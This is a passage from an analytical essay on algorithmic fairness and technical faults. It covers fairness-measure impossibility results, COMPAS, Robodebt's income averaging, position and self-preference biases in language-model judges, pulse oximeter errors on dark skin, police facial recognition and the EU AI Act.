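The false positive rate is $1 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 = 20\%$ for group A and $0.47 \times 0.25 \times 0.5 = 5.9\%$ for group B. If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ, unless the program never flags anyone wrongly. In the Broward County data that ProPublica used, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, a program with a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups would have false positive rates of about 45% and 28%. This conflict explains why COMPAS had to show some imbalance, but not exactly why it showed as much as it did.

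Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They asked for calibration within each group, for the same average score among people with the property in both groups, and for the same average score among people without it. Let $s_1$ and $s_0$ be these two averages within a group. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

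$$p\,s_1+(1-p)\,s_0=p \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \frac{s_0}{1-s_1}=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, with $s_1=1$ and $s_0=0$, when the fraction on the left is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the three conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The result does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to judges who estimate risks in their heads.

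A gap on one of these measures is therefore weak evidence of a technical fault. Whenever base rates differ between groups, an imperfect program must show a gap on at least one of them, even if it is working as it should.

Fairness measures can also miss a technical distortion, as they did in ProPublica's analysis. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had made a mistake in assembling its dataset, which left too large a share of reoffenders in it. The two-year reoffending rate came out at 45.1% instead of 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates hardly changed, because the false positive rate uses only people who did not reoffend and the false negative rate only people who did. This makes ProPublica's main finding more robust, but comparing error rates did not reveal a mistake that had raised the reoffending rate by almost a quarter. The predictive values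 did change. Chouldechova's base rates come from the same data and are probably too high, but the conflict between equal error rates and equal predictive values remains as long as the groups' base rates differ.

### A fault that affects everyone

In a hypothetical example, a screening program tests two groups of 1,000 patients, with 300 infected people in each. It misses 10% of the infected patients and flags 10% of the healthy ones, so it makes 30 + 70 = 100 wrong decisions per group. An update scrambles one of the program's inputs and raises both error rates to 40% in both groups, which results in 120 + 280 = 400 wrong decisions per group.

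No fairness measure from the three families registers the change. The error rates are still equal, so separation holds. The program flags 46% of each group where it used to flag 34%, so independence holds. The PPV has dropped from 79% to 39%, but it has dropped equally for both, so sufficiency holds too. An auditor who wrote down only the gaps would have a row of zeros before the update and the same row after it. If $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the groups' error rates and a fault adds the same amount $f$ to each, then

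$$(e_a+f)-(e_b+f)=e_a-e_b$$

and the fault disappears from the comparison.

An auditor has to compute the 40% before comparing it with anything, so a careful auditor may well notice it. But to object to the figure itself, the auditor needs some idea of how many errors are acceptable, and a measure of equality doesn't provide one.

Calibration in the strict sense is a partial exception. If the program also gives probabilities, and only 40% of the patients in each group with a score of 0.8 turn out to be infected, it is miscalibrated for both groups. Brian Hedden notes in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that strict calibration combines two conditions. The fairness condition is that a given score should correspond to the same share of positive cases in each group, and the accuracy condition is that this share should equal the score. The accuracy condition detects the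 scrambled input, and would do so even if there were only one group.

COMPAS also has a weakness of this shared kind. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), its predictions of violent reoffending had a false positive rate of 14.2% for Black defendants and 4.9% for white defendants, a 2.9-fold difference. A comparison between groups would show this gap but might miss the low overall PPV. At a base rate of 17.3%, the PPV was only 47%, so more than half of the defendants flagged as violent were not recorded as committing another violent offence. The paper projects a PPV of 18% at a base rate of 5%, which is closer to what courts deal with before trial. (Larson and colleagues had put the share of correct predictions of violence at 20%.) Rare events are hard to predict, so a low PPV need not come from a malfunction, but it matters to every defendant who is flagged.

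### A fault in the records

Suppose 300 people in each group of 1,000 need extra care. The records list all 300 in group A but only 200 in group B, because the other 100 never received a diagnosis. A model learns to reproduce the records perfectly.

The model makes no errors when measured against the records, so it satisfies separation and sufficiency perfectly, but it misses a third of the need in group B. The formulas for both criteria contain the label, $Y'$, but not the target. If the label is wrong for one group, the model's predictions and the labels the auditor checks them against are wrong in the same way, and more data of the same sort won't reveal the error.

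Independence does not use the label, and here it shows a gap, since the model selects 30% of group A and 20% of group B. But the gap would be the same if only 200 people in group B really needed care, so the measure can't show whether anything is wrong. Closing the gap by lot doesn't help much either. If the clinic randomly picks another 100 of the 800 people in group B whom the model left out, it can expect to reach 12 or 13 people who need care, and the other places will go to people who don't need them.

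Both sides of the COMPAS dispute relied on such a label. They checked the scores against new arrests, so uneven policing could distort both the error rates and the predictive values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, some critics prefer to use arrests for violent crime, which they think policing distorts less. The entry also describes an employer who judges applicants' reliability by references from previous employers. Those employers were quicker to call a woman unreliable than a man who had missed as many days. A model that predicted the references perfectly would reproduce this prejudice, and testing it against the references would not reveal the problem.

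An auditor can detect a fault like this with a second source of information about the target, such as the records of illness that Obermeyer and colleagues used to check the program that predicted health-care costs. The ordinary measures then work again. Measured against true need, the false negative rate is zero in group A and 33% in group B.

### Parity through worse service

Developers also use fairness measures as goals, and a program can meet such a goal by becoming less accurate. In the earlier example, defendants had scores of 0.8 or 0.2. If a court required equal error rates for both groups, a program using only these scores would make the fewest mistakes by flagging a random 68% or so of the high scorers in group A, and all the high scorers plus a random 8% or so of the low scorers in group B. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 13.5% and a false negative rate of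 46%.

The gaps have gone, but wrong decisions have risen from 200 to 297 in group A and from 200 to 239 in group B. In group B, the number of harmless people flagged has more than doubled, from 40 to 92. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) similarly observes that if predictions for Black defendants are made worse until false positive rates match, the court ends up detaining people through bad luck rather than because they are the riskiest defendants.

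The same paper notes that a group's false positive rate falls if the number of people who do not reoffend grows while the number of wrong detentions stays the same. The police could therefore lower the rate by making pointless arrests. If they arrested 500 more people from group A who posed no risk, and the program correctly gave them low scores, group A's false positive rate would drop from 20% to 10%. Everyone wrongly flagged before would still be flagged, and 500 more people would have been arrested needlessly.

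Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell use the term "levelling down" for pursuing equality by making some or all groups worse off. In a 2023 paper, they argued that it is widespread in research on fair machine learning because researchers treat a smaller gap between groups as an improvement without asking how it came about. They proposed minimum standards that a system must meet for every group, so that developers would have to improve its performance where it is worst. The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone avoid the problem in another way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and developers could improve it for that group without unreasonably compromising its predictions for others. Making the model worse for the advantaged group does not address this unfairness.

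### Distortions that only a comparison reveals

Fairness measures can still help find faults, because an overall error rate can hide a serious fault that affects few people. If a program fails for 1% of a majority of 950 people and 35% of a minority of 50, its overall error rate is about 2.7%, which many developers would accept. They would see the 35% only if they broke the errors down by group. Researchers used this kind of breakdown to discover that commercial face recognition systems failed far more often for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) cites this finding as an example of bias.

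Bellotti and Zhao list poor performance and bias as two separate risks of AI. Testers detect poor performance by measuring a model's overall errors on new data, and bias by comparing subpopulations. This division fits the examples well, because either test can miss what the other finds. Someone who looked only at the average error, for example, would have welcomed the update that corrected the hospital scale for men but not for women. Bellotti and Zhao also think that poor overall performance is not usually a risk in practice, because developers routinely measure it. This seems too optimistic, given that hundreds of hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently.

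When a gap appears, someone still has to find out whether it comes from a fault, different base rates or chance. Chance matters most in small groups. If a program's underlying false positive rate is 10% and a group includes only 20 people without the property, the observed rate will be zero about one time in eight, and 20% or more about as often. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) therefore recommends statistical tests that take a group's size into account, instead of a fixed limit on the gap. For very small groups, such a test will often be inconclusive because there are too few data.

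The absence of a gap doesn't prove much either. Suppose a program wrongly flags 20% of healthy Black women and healthy white men, but no healthy Black men or white women. If the four groups are equally large, the false positive rate is 10% for each sex and 10% for each race. Michael Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. Grazioso and colleagues add that a gap can also disappear when auditors reduce several possible decisions to two. Suppose a hospital program sorts patients into "urgent", "soon" and "routine", and misplaces a tenth of the urgent patients in each of two groups. If it moves those patients to "soon" in one group and to "routine" in the other, a check that compares "urgent" with everything else will still show no gap.

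Opposite biases can also cancel out within a single model. A lender's model might give women extra credit for long employment and mark them down for part-time work, so that men and women receive loans equally often. A woman who works part-time is still at a disadvantage, even though other women gain. Ferrara describes detecting such cases with a second model, which tries to predict a person's group from how much each fact about them contributed to the lender's decision. If it does better than chance, the lender's model is treating the groups differently in Ferrara's sense. However, the contributions could also differ because women's and men's working lives differ, so this result does not show that the treatment is unjustified.

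Grazioso and colleagues conclude from work on EU law that statistical parity neither proves discrimination nor rules it out. They think a disparity may still be enough in court to make the defendant prove that it did not discriminate. In engineering, an unexplained disparity could similarly be a reason to ask the developers to account for it.

### Hedden's coins

Hedden goes further and argues that most of the measures are not even conditions of fairness. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* describes a case in which each person randomly receives a coin and then a place in one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A program uses that number as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. The program seems perfectly fair, because nobody could make better predictions and it ignores the rooms.

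Room A has 12 people with coins marked 0.75 and 8 with coins marked 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins marked 0.6 and 10 with coins marked 0.4. If the coins land in line with their labels, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rate is 10% in A and 40% in B, and the PPV is 75% in A and 60% in B. The program predicts heads for 60% of room A and 50% of room B. Of eleven measures that Hedden takes from the literature, the program violates ten and satisfies only calibration within groups. It violates them because the coins in room A are further from 0.5, so it makes fewer mistakes there.

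If a perfectly fair program can violate a measure, then satisfying the measure is not necessary for fairness. Hedden does not discuss technical distortion, but the example also shows that unequal error rates do not prove a malfunction. The program's error rates differ even though it has no fault of any kind. The impossibility results don't require this gap, because the base rates are equal.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that the number on a coin describes that coin and can be checked by tossing it many times. A defendant's risk score comes from what other, similar people did, because a court can't repeatedly release the same person to see how often each outcome occurs. They argue that people have a claim to be treated as individuals, and that judging someone by other people's data goes against it. On their view, the coin example can show that predictions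 in general don't need equal error rates to be fair, but predictions about people may have to meet further conditions, which could include equal error rates.

This reply shows that the coin example alone cannot settle what fairness requires for defendants, but it is less convincing as a defence of the measures. Hedden also describes a version with real behaviour, such as reoffending, in which a perfectly calibrated program scores people and someone then assigns them to the two rooms at random. The error rates may again differ between the rooms, and it is hard to see how that could make the program unfair to anyone because of their room. Also, if it is objectionable to judge people by what others did, equalising the error rates doesn't remove the objection, because the court would still judge everyone that way.

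Calibration, the one measure that survives the argument, also has critics. It is meant to ensure that a score means the same for everyone. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), Lily Hu disputes that it ensures this, because everyone belongs to many groups at once. Suppose that the 500 high scorers in group A of the court example consist of 250 tenants, 225 of whom reoffend, and 250 homeowners, 175 of whom do. Their overall reoffending rate is 80%, which matches their score of 0.8, but the rate is 90% among the tenants and 70% among the homeowners. Only perfect predictions would be calibrated for every possible grouping. In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi (2022) argues that a lack of calibration between groups is unfair in some cases but not in others.

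Hedden accepts that violating one of the other measures may be some evidence of unfairness. Deborah Hellman holds a similar view about the balance between false positives and false negatives, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A different balance for Black and white defendants might mean that someone cares less about jailing harmless Black people, but it might also come from the base rates. In the court example, group A has one false positive for every false negative, while group B has one false positive for every four false negatives, although the court treats a score of 0.8 the same for both.

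### Can an error that affects everyone be unfair?

All the measures so far compare groups. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1974 that justice doesn't always depend on comparison. He called justice comparative when what a person is due depends on what others get, as when people divide a pie. If someone has promised a person the whole pie, what that person is due depends only on facts about them, and Feinberg called this kind of justice noncomparative.

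The comparative and noncomparative ideas of justice can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* gives the example of a committee that has fewer honours to award than equally deserving candidates. If it honours only some of them, it treats like cases differently. If it honours nobody, it treats them equally, but each gets less than they deserve. The noncomparative idea thus explains what is wrong with this small case of levelling down.

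On the noncomparative view, a hospital that gives every patient too much of a drug can treat all of them unfairly, because each was owed a correct dose regardless of what the others received. Some philosophers would call this an injustice and keep the word "unfair" for comparisons, but the patients' complaint is the same under either term.

The wider idea needs a limit, because otherwise every mistake would count as an injustice. *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes a program that does its job badly in general from a good program that is wrong about one person. People can reasonably claim a right not to be judged by the first, but a right never to suffer an error would rule out every medical test. In the screening example, an error rate of 10% may have been the best that anyone could achieve, in which case the patients it affected were unlucky. After the update, patients could say that the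 hospital owed them better, because it had been using a better program the week before.

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman instead object to arbitrary decisions when they exclude someone from an important opportunity. The same entry describes a bank whose data happen to include several borrowers named Jamila who defaulted, so its program learns to reject anyone with that name. If the name is not standing in for race, Creel and Hellman see nothing morally troubling in the arbitrariness itself. They do object if every lender uses the same program, because then a woman called Jamila cannot borrow anywhere. This objection does not require the program to treat any social group worse than another.

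So the concept of fairness can cover technical faults that affect everyone, even though the usual measures cannot detect them. Detecting them would take a standard that does not depend on comparing groups, such as a rule that a program may miss no more than 15% of the cases in any group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose minimum standards of this type. Such a rule would have stopped the update that raised the error rates from 10% to 40%. It would still have passed the model that learned from group B's incomplete records, because the model missed no one when measured against those records.

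## Which technical faults harm people without discriminating, and when do they become discrimination?

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government wrongly told hundreds of thousands of people that they owed it money, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. A rule about acceptable error rates would have been useful there. The scheme used no machine learning. It mainly worked by dividing a person's annual income by 26 to estimate what they earned each fortnight.

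### How Robodebt invented debts

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office often had only one income figure for the whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the welfare agency divided the annual income equally across 26 fortnights and compared this average with what the person had declared. If the average was higher, the agency asked the person for evidence that they had not under-reported, and demanded repayment if they didn't provide it.

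Suppose, to simplify the rules, that the benefit is \$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above \$100. A woman works full-time for half the tax year at \$2,000 a fortnight, then studies for the other half, earning nothing and receiving the full benefit. Her annual income is \$26,000, or \$1,000 a fortnight on average, so the program calculates her benefit as if she had earned \$1,000 in each fortnight of study. At that income her benefit would have been \$450 lower, so over 13 fortnights she appears to owe \$5,850. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, raising the supposed debt to \$6,435, although she declared everything correctly and owes nothing. Deanna Amato, whose court case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, had also worked full-time for six months and then studied.

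People who received benefits all year could get false debts too. Take a man who earns \$400 and nothing in alternate fortnights. His average is \$200, which is correct for the year as a whole. But in the 13 fortnights without work the program assumes \$200 of income, cuts his benefit by \$50 each time and arrives at a debt of \$650. In the other 13 fortnights it assumes too little income, but the comparison looks only for fortnights in which the average exceeds the declared amount. If $y_t$ is the income in fortnight $t$ and $\bar y$ the average, then

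$$\sum_{t=1}^{26}(\bar y-y_t)=0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{26}\max(0,\ \bar y-y_t)>0$$

unless every fortnight's income is the same. So the estimate of income has no statistical bias over the year, while the estimate of debt, which depends on the second sum, is biased upwards.

Very few recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year. An expert who analysed government data for the Royal Commission into the scheme reports on Austaxpolicy that the share was less than 3% for those on youth payments, about 5% for unemployed people and students on other payments, and 5% to 10% for parents. Most of the others had fortnights when their income differed from their average by more than \$200.

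According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), 99,404 people had debts based on averaging by late January 2017, or 76% of everyone the online system had processed. The government eventually refunded \$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of \$1.751 billion. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a judge approved a settlement of \$548.5 million in June 2026, on top of an earlier one of \$112 million. The new settlement includes \$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, an average of \$3,800 each. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than \$2.4 billion.

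Officials had ample warning. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. A 2015 pilot suggested that 60% of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably wrong, according to extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the proposal for cabinet and the other by misleading the Ombudsman.

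The averaging rule harmed and wronged people, but it is hard to call it discrimination between recipients. On every type of payment, it misdescribed at least nine in ten people with earnings, so the differences between students, parents and the unemployed were comparatively small. Recipients could also be compared with other citizens, whose debts the government would hardly have treated this way. That comparison supports an objection to how the state treats poor people, which would apply even if the rule had no arithmetical fault.

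The online system comes closer to discrimination. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond on the website. The Royal Commission pointed out that many recipients had neither the means nor the ability to do so. Disability and old age can make a website harder to use, so this requirement probably put some protected groups at a particular disadvantage, even though it was the same for everyone.

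### Language models as judges

Companies and researchers now use language models to compare texts, most often the answers of other language models. The results can depend on things unrelated to quality, such as which answer comes first.

The usual test is to show a judge the same two answers in both orders. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran this test and subtracted the changes that occurred when they sent the same prompt twice. Swapping the answers changed 37 of every 100 verdicts by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 by GPT-4o, both older models, but no more than 6 by any of five language models from 2026. The effect was stronger than in those five in typed decision models, a new and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of text. For one of these, the swap changed 24 verdicts in 100.

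*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports less reassuring results. Four LLM judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to name a winner. They chose the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs. But a judge that chose at random each time would do so in 50% of pairs, so the higher figure could come from guessing between similar summaries as well as from a preference for one position.

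*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) directly measured how much 21 judges preferred an answer because of its position. The most biased, Qwen 3 8B, favoured one position about 69% of the time, and the least biased was within 0.2 percentage points of 50%. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were both strongly biased and highly consistent when they judged the same pair again, like a scale that always reads 2 kg too heavy. An average can also hide position bias. If a judge always picks the first answer in 20 pairs out of 100 and always the second in another 20, it chooses each position half the time overall, yet order alone decides 40 of the pairs.

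The results for length depend heavily on the method. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between two answers, with values below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one ranged from −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4 to +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, which had shown virtually no effect in the other study. Soumik's method seems better suited to isolating length, because the answers in ordinary pairs may also differ in quality. Layout had the largest effect in Soumik's study. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two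 human readers.

A model's preference for its own writing is harder to measure, because a model that rates its own answer highest may be right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known papers on the subject and added comparisons in which the judge's own answer did not appear. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference came from the judges' uncertainty. Some of it still seems to be real. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own outputs with others' outputs that were equally predictable to the judges, and still found self-preference in programming tasks, though it almost disappeared on health questions.

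A model's sensitivity to the order of texts may harm nobody when it compares answers from other models, but it matters more when the texts represent people. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models decided simulated legal cases after reading arguments for both parties. Reversing the order of the parties changed some verdicts, and eight of the models showed a significant preference for one position in the order. A person who lost a real case for this reason would be harmed by a technical fault, but not because of any group they belonged to.

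The same fault could easily discriminate. Imagine an employer whose software shows a model two applicants at a time in alphabetical order, and the model favours whoever comes first. By the census figures that Stinson uses, Asian and Pacific Islander applicants would be about nine times as likely as white applicants to have a surname beginning with X, Y or Z and so to come second in nearly every comparison. If the software put each pair in random order, the model would be just as biased and the connection with ethnic origin would be gone. (Asking in both orders and averaging the results is better still, because it removes the effect of position altogether.)

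Testers who look only for reactions to group labels would miss this. In some prompts, Lukassen and colleagues added a sentence giving one of the assistants an identity, such as "female" or "refugee". The added sentence changed no more verdicts than a note calling the assistant a software engineer. They warn that this result does not show that the judges treat these groups fairly, because identity normally appears in names, dialect or subject matter.

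### Are applicants without AI tools discriminated against?

Laurito and colleagues' *AI-AI Bias* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025) tested whether language models prefer machine-written text in general. The study used descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had one description written by a human and one by each of five models. The same models then chose between the human description and a machine-written one.

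*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed the results. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. The paper also tested whether each model favoured its own writing, by checking whether it chose its own product descriptions more often than other models' results would predict. Models chose their own in 78.8% of cases and those of other models in 77.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. Across all three kinds of text, the difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The result suggests that these models, which include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and are now old, tended to choose machine-written text in general and did not especially favour their own.

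Xu, Li and Jiang's *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models screening applicants similarly favoured CVs they had written themselves over ones written by people, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs. Comparing a model's CVs only with human ones cannot show whether the model favours its own style or machine-written text in general. Applicants would need to guess which model the employer uses in the first case, but could use any good model in the second.

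The paper measures the preference with two fairness measures, statistical parity and equal opportunity, but it compares groups of CVs sorted by who wrote them. Measures designed to detect discrimination between people can therefore also detect a technical distortion, if researchers define the groups by its suspected cause. Detecting a distortion this way does not show that it discriminates against a social group.

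People who write their own CVs are clearly at a disadvantage in such a system, and an unfair one, since the style of a CV says little about most jobs. Whether they are discriminated against depends on who they are. Suppose that 30% of applicants with machine-written CVs reach the shortlist and 20% of equally qualified applicants without them, and that 80% of younger applicants use a model but only 50% of older ones. The chance of reaching the shortlist is then

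$$0.8\times 30\%+0.2\times 20\%=28\%$$

for younger applicants and 25% for older ones. A 50% advantage for individuals has become a 12% advantage for a group. An auditor who compared only the age groups might dismiss the gap as too small to matter, although half the older applicants face the full disadvantage. If both age groups used the tools equally often, the gap would close, but the people without them would be no better off.

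Rejecting machine-written CVs would not clearly be an improvement, because people who apply in a second language or have dyslexia may rely on such tools to describe their abilities properly. A more promising approach is to rewrite all CVs in one style before judging them. Żatuchin cites a study in which rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half, though an employer would have to check that the rewriting didn't change anyone's stated qualifications.

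### Rejected by the same model everywhere

The harm from a preference like this also depends on how many employers share it. Creel and Hellman object to lenders all using the same program, and in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) they extend the objection to different algorithms trained on the same data.

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants, and 10,000 suitable people apply to all five. If the errors are independent, the chance of five wrong rejections is $0.2^5$, or 0.032%, so about 3 people are rejected everywhere. If the employers all use the same model and it gives each person the same result every time, 2,000 people are rejected everywhere. The total number of wrong rejections is 10,000 in both cases, and each employer has the same error rate, so an audit of any one employer would find no difference.

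Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. In 2023, Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues examined commercial programs for text, images and speech on 11 datasets. They found that some people got a wrong result from every program, and that this happened more often than if the programs' errors were independent. When a program improved, it mostly corrected errors for people whom another program had already classified correctly. In 2025, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reported that on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. So an applicant can't rely on a second employer to correct the first one's mistake, even if the two use models from different companies. However, these studies measured shared errors in test data, not how many people are turned down by every employer in an actual job market.

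If a shared model rejects people because of an unusual font or a gap in the wording of a form, the people it excludes may have nothing else in common. But shared errors can also be connected with a social group, even when that connection is less visible elsewhere. Toups and colleagues also studied the diagnosis of skin conditions, where both models and human experts did worse on some skin tones than others. The cases that all the models got wrong showed a further racial disparity, which did not appear when the researchers examined the human experts in the same way.

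### Oxygen readings on dark skin

Some technical faults depend on a person's physical traits, so they affect some groups more than others from the start. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Blood absorbs the two colours differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, and the device estimates oxygen saturation from the ratio of the two absorptions. Manufacturers work out how to convert ratios to percentages by comparing them with oxygen levels measured in volunteers' blood samples. But skin pigment also absorbs light, and a conversion that fits light skin can give readings that are too high on dark skin.

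Michael Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared oximeter readings with blood tests taken within minutes of them. For readings of 92% to 96%, which doctors would often find acceptable, they counted how often the blood test showed a saturation below 88%. At the University of Michigan's hospital, this happened in 88 of 749 measurements for Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 for white patients (3.6%). In a second dataset from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. The study used patients' recorded race rather than their skin colour, which varies a lot within each group, so the figures probably understate the difference between very dark and very light skin.

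A hospital that gives extra oxygen to every patient whose reading is below 92% will therefore miss more of the Black patients who need it. In a study of patients with COVID-19, Ashraf Fawzy and colleagues (2022) found that overestimated readings were associated with delays in recognizing that Black and Hispanic patients qualified for treatment.

Pigment makes the measurement physically more difficult, but that doesn't excuse manufacturers for barely testing devices on dark skin. Researchers had described the problem by 1990. In its 2013 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nevertheless asked for only two participants with dark skin in a test, or 15% of the participants if that was more. In a January 2025 draft, the FDA proposed testing medical oximeters on at least 150 people with a wide range of skin tones. Such guidance does not bind manufacturers, and new tests alone won't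 fix or replace the older devices that hospitals already own.

### Police facial recognition

The error rates of facial recognition programs depend partly on a threshold that the user can change. British police use such a program to search the custody photographs in the Police National Database for a face, such as one from a security camera. The program gives each photograph a similarity score and returns those that score above the threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more of the right people but also returns more of the wrong ones.

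In December 2025, the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the program. The laboratory measured how often a search returned at least one candidate when the person was not in the database. At a low threshold, this false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

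The Guardian reported that police leaders had learned of the bias in September 2024 and had ordered forces to use a higher threshold. This reduced the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and police leaders reversed the decision the following month. After the tests became public, the Home Office said it had bought a replacement that showed no statistically significant bias in independent testing. It also asked the police inspectorate to review how forces use the technology.

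In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory tested a different program, which police use to scan crowds. At a threshold of 0.6, the differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant, but at lower thresholds the program produced significantly more false positives for Black people. Whether the same software treated ethnic groups differently in practice therefore depended on the threshold a police officer chose.

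Officers are supposed to check every candidate from a face recognition program before acting, and a careful check reduces the harm from false positives. But a false positive still gives the officer a plausible suspect, who may look a lot like the person in the picture, and the program will match innocent Black women far more often than innocent white men.

### When does a distortion become discrimination?

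These cases suggest four conditions under which a technical distortion becomes discrimination. It has to expose some people to more harm than others, this exposure has to be correlated with a protected characteristic, a decision or service has to depend on the distorted result, and there must be no adequate justification. (An employer who deliberately rejects women discriminates without any distortion, so these are not conditions for discrimination in general.)

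| Case | Unequal exposure | Correlation with a protected characteristic | Decision or service | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's averaging | Yes, for people with uneven incomes | Weak among recipients with earnings | Demands for repayment | None |
| A judge that favours the first applicant, random order | Only by chance | No | Hiring | None |
| The same judge, alphabetical order | Yes | Yes, through surnames | Hiring | None |
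| Preference for machine-written CVs | Yes | Depends on who uses the tools | Hiring | Weak |
| One model shared by many employers | Yes, the same people lose each time | Not necessarily | Access to most jobs | Weak |
| Pulse oximeters | Yes | Yes, ethnic origin | Treatment | Weak where better testing would help |
| Police searches at a low threshold | Yes | Yes, ethnic origin and sex | Investigations | More leads, but disputed |

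The first condition has to refer to harm as well as error, as the hospital scale shows. The scale's readings don't discriminate, because their error is the same for everyone. But the resulting overdose is most dangerous for children, and age is a protected characteristic in many countries. A hospital that knew this and kept using the scale in its children's ward would have a hard time denying that it discriminated.

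Exposure to errors can also be unequal because of how people use a system. If a facial recognition program had a false positive rate of 0.1% for everyone, but police ran three times as many searches per person for Black people as for white people, Black people would still face three times as many wrong leads per person, and no test of the software would reveal this.

The second condition is harder to apply, because almost any harm is slightly correlated with some protected characteristic. Tall people hit their heads on low doors more often, for example, and most tall people are men. If every such correlation were enough, nearly all technical harm would be discrimination, and the word would no longer be useful. So the correlation has to be strong enough to matter, but there is no natural threshold. The oximeter disparity, where the rate for Black patients was about three times the rate for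 white patients, is well above any reasonable threshold, but the difference between 28% and 25% in the CV example may not be.

The third condition separates a defect from its consequences, because discrimination requires treating or affecting someone. An unused oximeter disadvantages nobody, and neither does a facial recognition program that police have stopped using. Both would still produce unequal errors if used, so someone who defines bias as a state or a disposition can call them biased.

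The justification often depends on what else the people in charge could have done. For the police searches, they could have raised the threshold, and for a while they did. The lower threshold produced more possible matches (56% against 14%), but those figures don't show how many of the extra matches were correct. To justify the lower setting, the police would have to show how many more crimes it helped solve and why a more accurate program could not have given them the same benefit. A developer has a better excuse for a new fault that nobody could have discovered, but only until someone publishes the error rates.

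## How does the law separate bias, discrimination and unsafe defects?

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, will require developers of "high-risk" systems to look for some of these faults before selling them. High-risk systems include software for hiring, education and policing, as well as many medical devices. The central provision is paragraph 2(f) of *Article 10*, in the European Commission's online copy of the current text. It requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to examine its data for possible biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Under point (g), the provider must then take appropriate measures against the biases it finds.

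Because of the "or", a bias can fall under this rule by endangering people's health, even if it puts no group at a disadvantage. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, similarly refers to the adverse effects of biases, "including discrimination". In the Act, then, bias is the wider concept, and discrimination is one of its possible effects.

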